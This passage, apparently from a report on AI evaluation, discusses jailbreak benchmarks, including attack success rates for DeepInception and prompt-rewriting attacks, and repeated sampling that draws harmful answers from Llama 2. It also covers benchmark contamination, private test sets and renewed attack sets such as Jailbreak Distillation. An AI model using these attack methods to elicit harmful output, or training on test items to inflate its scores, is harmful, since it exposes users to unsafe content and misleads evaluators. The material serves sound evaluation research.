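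Changing the number of attempts also reversed a ranking. On the Vicuna model, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, and an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 responses. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. Sampling error over 50 requests is unlikely to explain either gap, but the researchers ran the experiment only once and claim no statistical significance. They also reduced the number of separate searches in the rewriting attack from five to one, so the number of responses isn't the only possible cause of the reversal.

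The formula for independent attempts overestimates DeepInception's success over repeated attempts. With p = 32%, the formula gives a success rate of 85% of requests after five attempts, but the observed rate was 66%. The gap plausibly arises because some requests are harder than others, although 50 requests are too few to rule out chance.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, without any attack and at a common default temperature. None of the requests had succeeded in the single-response test. With 100 responses, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by Qwen3-30B. It was about 42% by an informal manual review.

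If all requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.7% per response would reach 50% after 100 attempts. A test with one response to each of the 50 requests would then find no failures about 71% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers rare without ruling them out, but they treat this as a hypothesis because some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge misclassified.

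### How benchmarks age

Public items can enter a model's training data, either by accident or because a developer wants a better score. Maple and colleagues add that developers can optimise against a public judge, and that the more material is public, the harder it is to show that a model wasn't trained on it. They cite BenchRisk, an assessment that found most public benchmarks have almost no useful lifespan.

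Developers also patch models against known attacks, which is good for users but makes an old attack set less representative of current threats. The PHANTOM results may show this. Claude Opus 4.7 did far better than version 4.6 on MML items but far worse on BAP items. Version 4.8 showed the same pattern, failing on 14.6% of MML items and 38.7% of BAP items. A narrow fix for attacks like MML could explain this pattern, but so could a new content filter or other changes between versions.

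A benchmark of image corruptions can age even if no one trains on it. The blur, noise and similar changes in ImageNet-C were unusual for models trained on clean ImageNet photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that they are no longer unusual for models trained on huge web collections such as LAION, which already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed images. A good score on ImageNet-C may now reflect familiarity with the corruptions rather than an ability to cope with new ones.

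They designed six artificial distortions as a replacement, such as rebuilding a picture from small tiles of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. Applying each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 photographs in 16 classes produces about 131,000 images.

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think ImageNet-C has aged. First, they easily found LAION images with similar corruptions. Second, modern models had similar, fairly high scores on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but differed widely on LAION-C. Third, ImageNet-C's image features were closer to LAION's than LAION-C's were, with a distance of about 40 compared with 70 on a standard measure called FID.

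The first reason is the most direct, although it doesn't show how much the exposure helped. The other two are weaker because even a familiar distortion can lower accuracy and increase the distance if it is strong. Li and colleagues set the highest strengths so that either people or a standard model would do no better than guessing, which makes LAION-C difficult by design. Training otherwise identical models with and without corrupted images would be a better test.

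Another of their experiments shows how quickly LAION-C itself could age. To test whether the distorted images were still recognisable, they trained a large model further on about 336,000 other ImageNet images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy across the six types rose from 57% to 88%, while its accuracy on undistorted photographs fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. The researchers ask others not to train on LAION-C. A developer who ignored this request could gain about 30 points without making the model more robust to anything else.

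LAION-C's distortions are also less likely than fog or motion blur to occur in ordinary use. LAION-C is a better test of how a model handles unfamiliar images, but evaluators still need images of fog to learn how a camera system will perform in those conditions.

### Private, renewed and newly collected sets

Designers can slow ageing by keeping items secret, or replace old items with new ones. Each remedy makes it harder either to check the results or to compare them over time:

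| Remedy | Comparability over time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Good while the items stay secret | Outsiders can't inspect the items or repeat the test |
| Renewed attacks | Rankings mostly survive, but failure rates may shift | Computing time and retesting older models |
| Newly collected items | Failure rates may shift with people, places and equipment | People's time, and retesting older models |

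#### Private test sets

MLCommons publishes its methods, attack categories and judge error rates, but withholds the attack prompts and the code that produces them. Authorised auditors and researchers can see the full evidence under controlled conditions, and a member organisation has reviewed the attacks. Withholding the prompts and code also keeps ready-made attacks away from people who would misuse them, but it means most readers have to trust the auditors.

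Test items are harder to keep secret when evaluators test a closed model over the internet, because they have to send the items to the company that runs it. All eight systems in the MLCommons study are open-weight, so evaluators can run them on their own computers.

The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark is only partly private because its 264 seed prompts come from a public practice set. If developers trained on those prompts, the failure rate without an attack might fall from 11% to 5% while the rate under attack stayed at 19%. The resilience gap would then grow from 8 to 14 percentage points, and the systems would look less robust even though they had become safer on plain requests.

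Testing a model on both public and private items can reveal such training. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark without attacks, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, divided between a public practice set and a private test set. With about 12,000 prompts in each set and a failure rate of 10%, the margin of error on the difference between the two failure rates is about ±0.8 percentage points if the prompts are independent. If the sets are equally difficult, a model that does several points better on the public one has probably been trained on it or on something similar.

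#### Renewed attacks

*Jailbreak Distillation* describes a way to replace text-only attacks regularly. Zhang and colleagues ran existing attack methods on four small open models (the development models) and selected their 500 prompts from the resulting pool. As with any stored set, all the models under test receive the same prompts, but the designers can rerun the procedure when new models or attack methods appear.

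Choosing the most successful prompts overall made the attacks transfer better. Their average success rate on other models was 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for prompts chosen at random from the same pool.

To test whether renewal changes the ranking, the researchers built a second set with none of the original 500 prompts and ranked ten models on both. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = 1 − 2d/(number of model pairs)

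Here d is the number of model pairs that the two sets rank differently. Ten models make 45 pairs, and the published τ of 0.82 corresponds to four reversals. This is encouraging, but the models' failure rates ranged from 7% to over 97%, which makes most pairs easy to order. The second set also used the same requests, attack methods and development models. A set built with newer attacks would protect better against ageing, but its ranking might differ more.

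Zhang and colleagues leave image-text attacks to future work. The same procedure should be possible with images, although Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest it would work better for readable text and scenes than for optimised pixels.

#### Newly collected items

Photographs taken after a model was trained can't have been in its training data. New photographs also let designers update the objects, languages and situations in a benchmark. However, scores may shift even if the ranking of models hardly changes, as happened between SCAM and RTA-100. If RTA-100 had been the next edition of SCAM, ViT-B-32 would have appeared almost nine points worse even though the model hadn't changed.

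Designers can correct for this by testing some older models on each new edition. Suppose model A failed on 40% of the first edition and fails on 55% of the second, while a newer model, B, fails on 45% of the second. B is 10 points better than A on the same items, even though its failure rate is higher than A's was on the first edition. The comparison works only if A is still available in its original form and neither model was trained on the new items. Companies can change or withdraw closed models, so designers should include several open models whose files they can keep.
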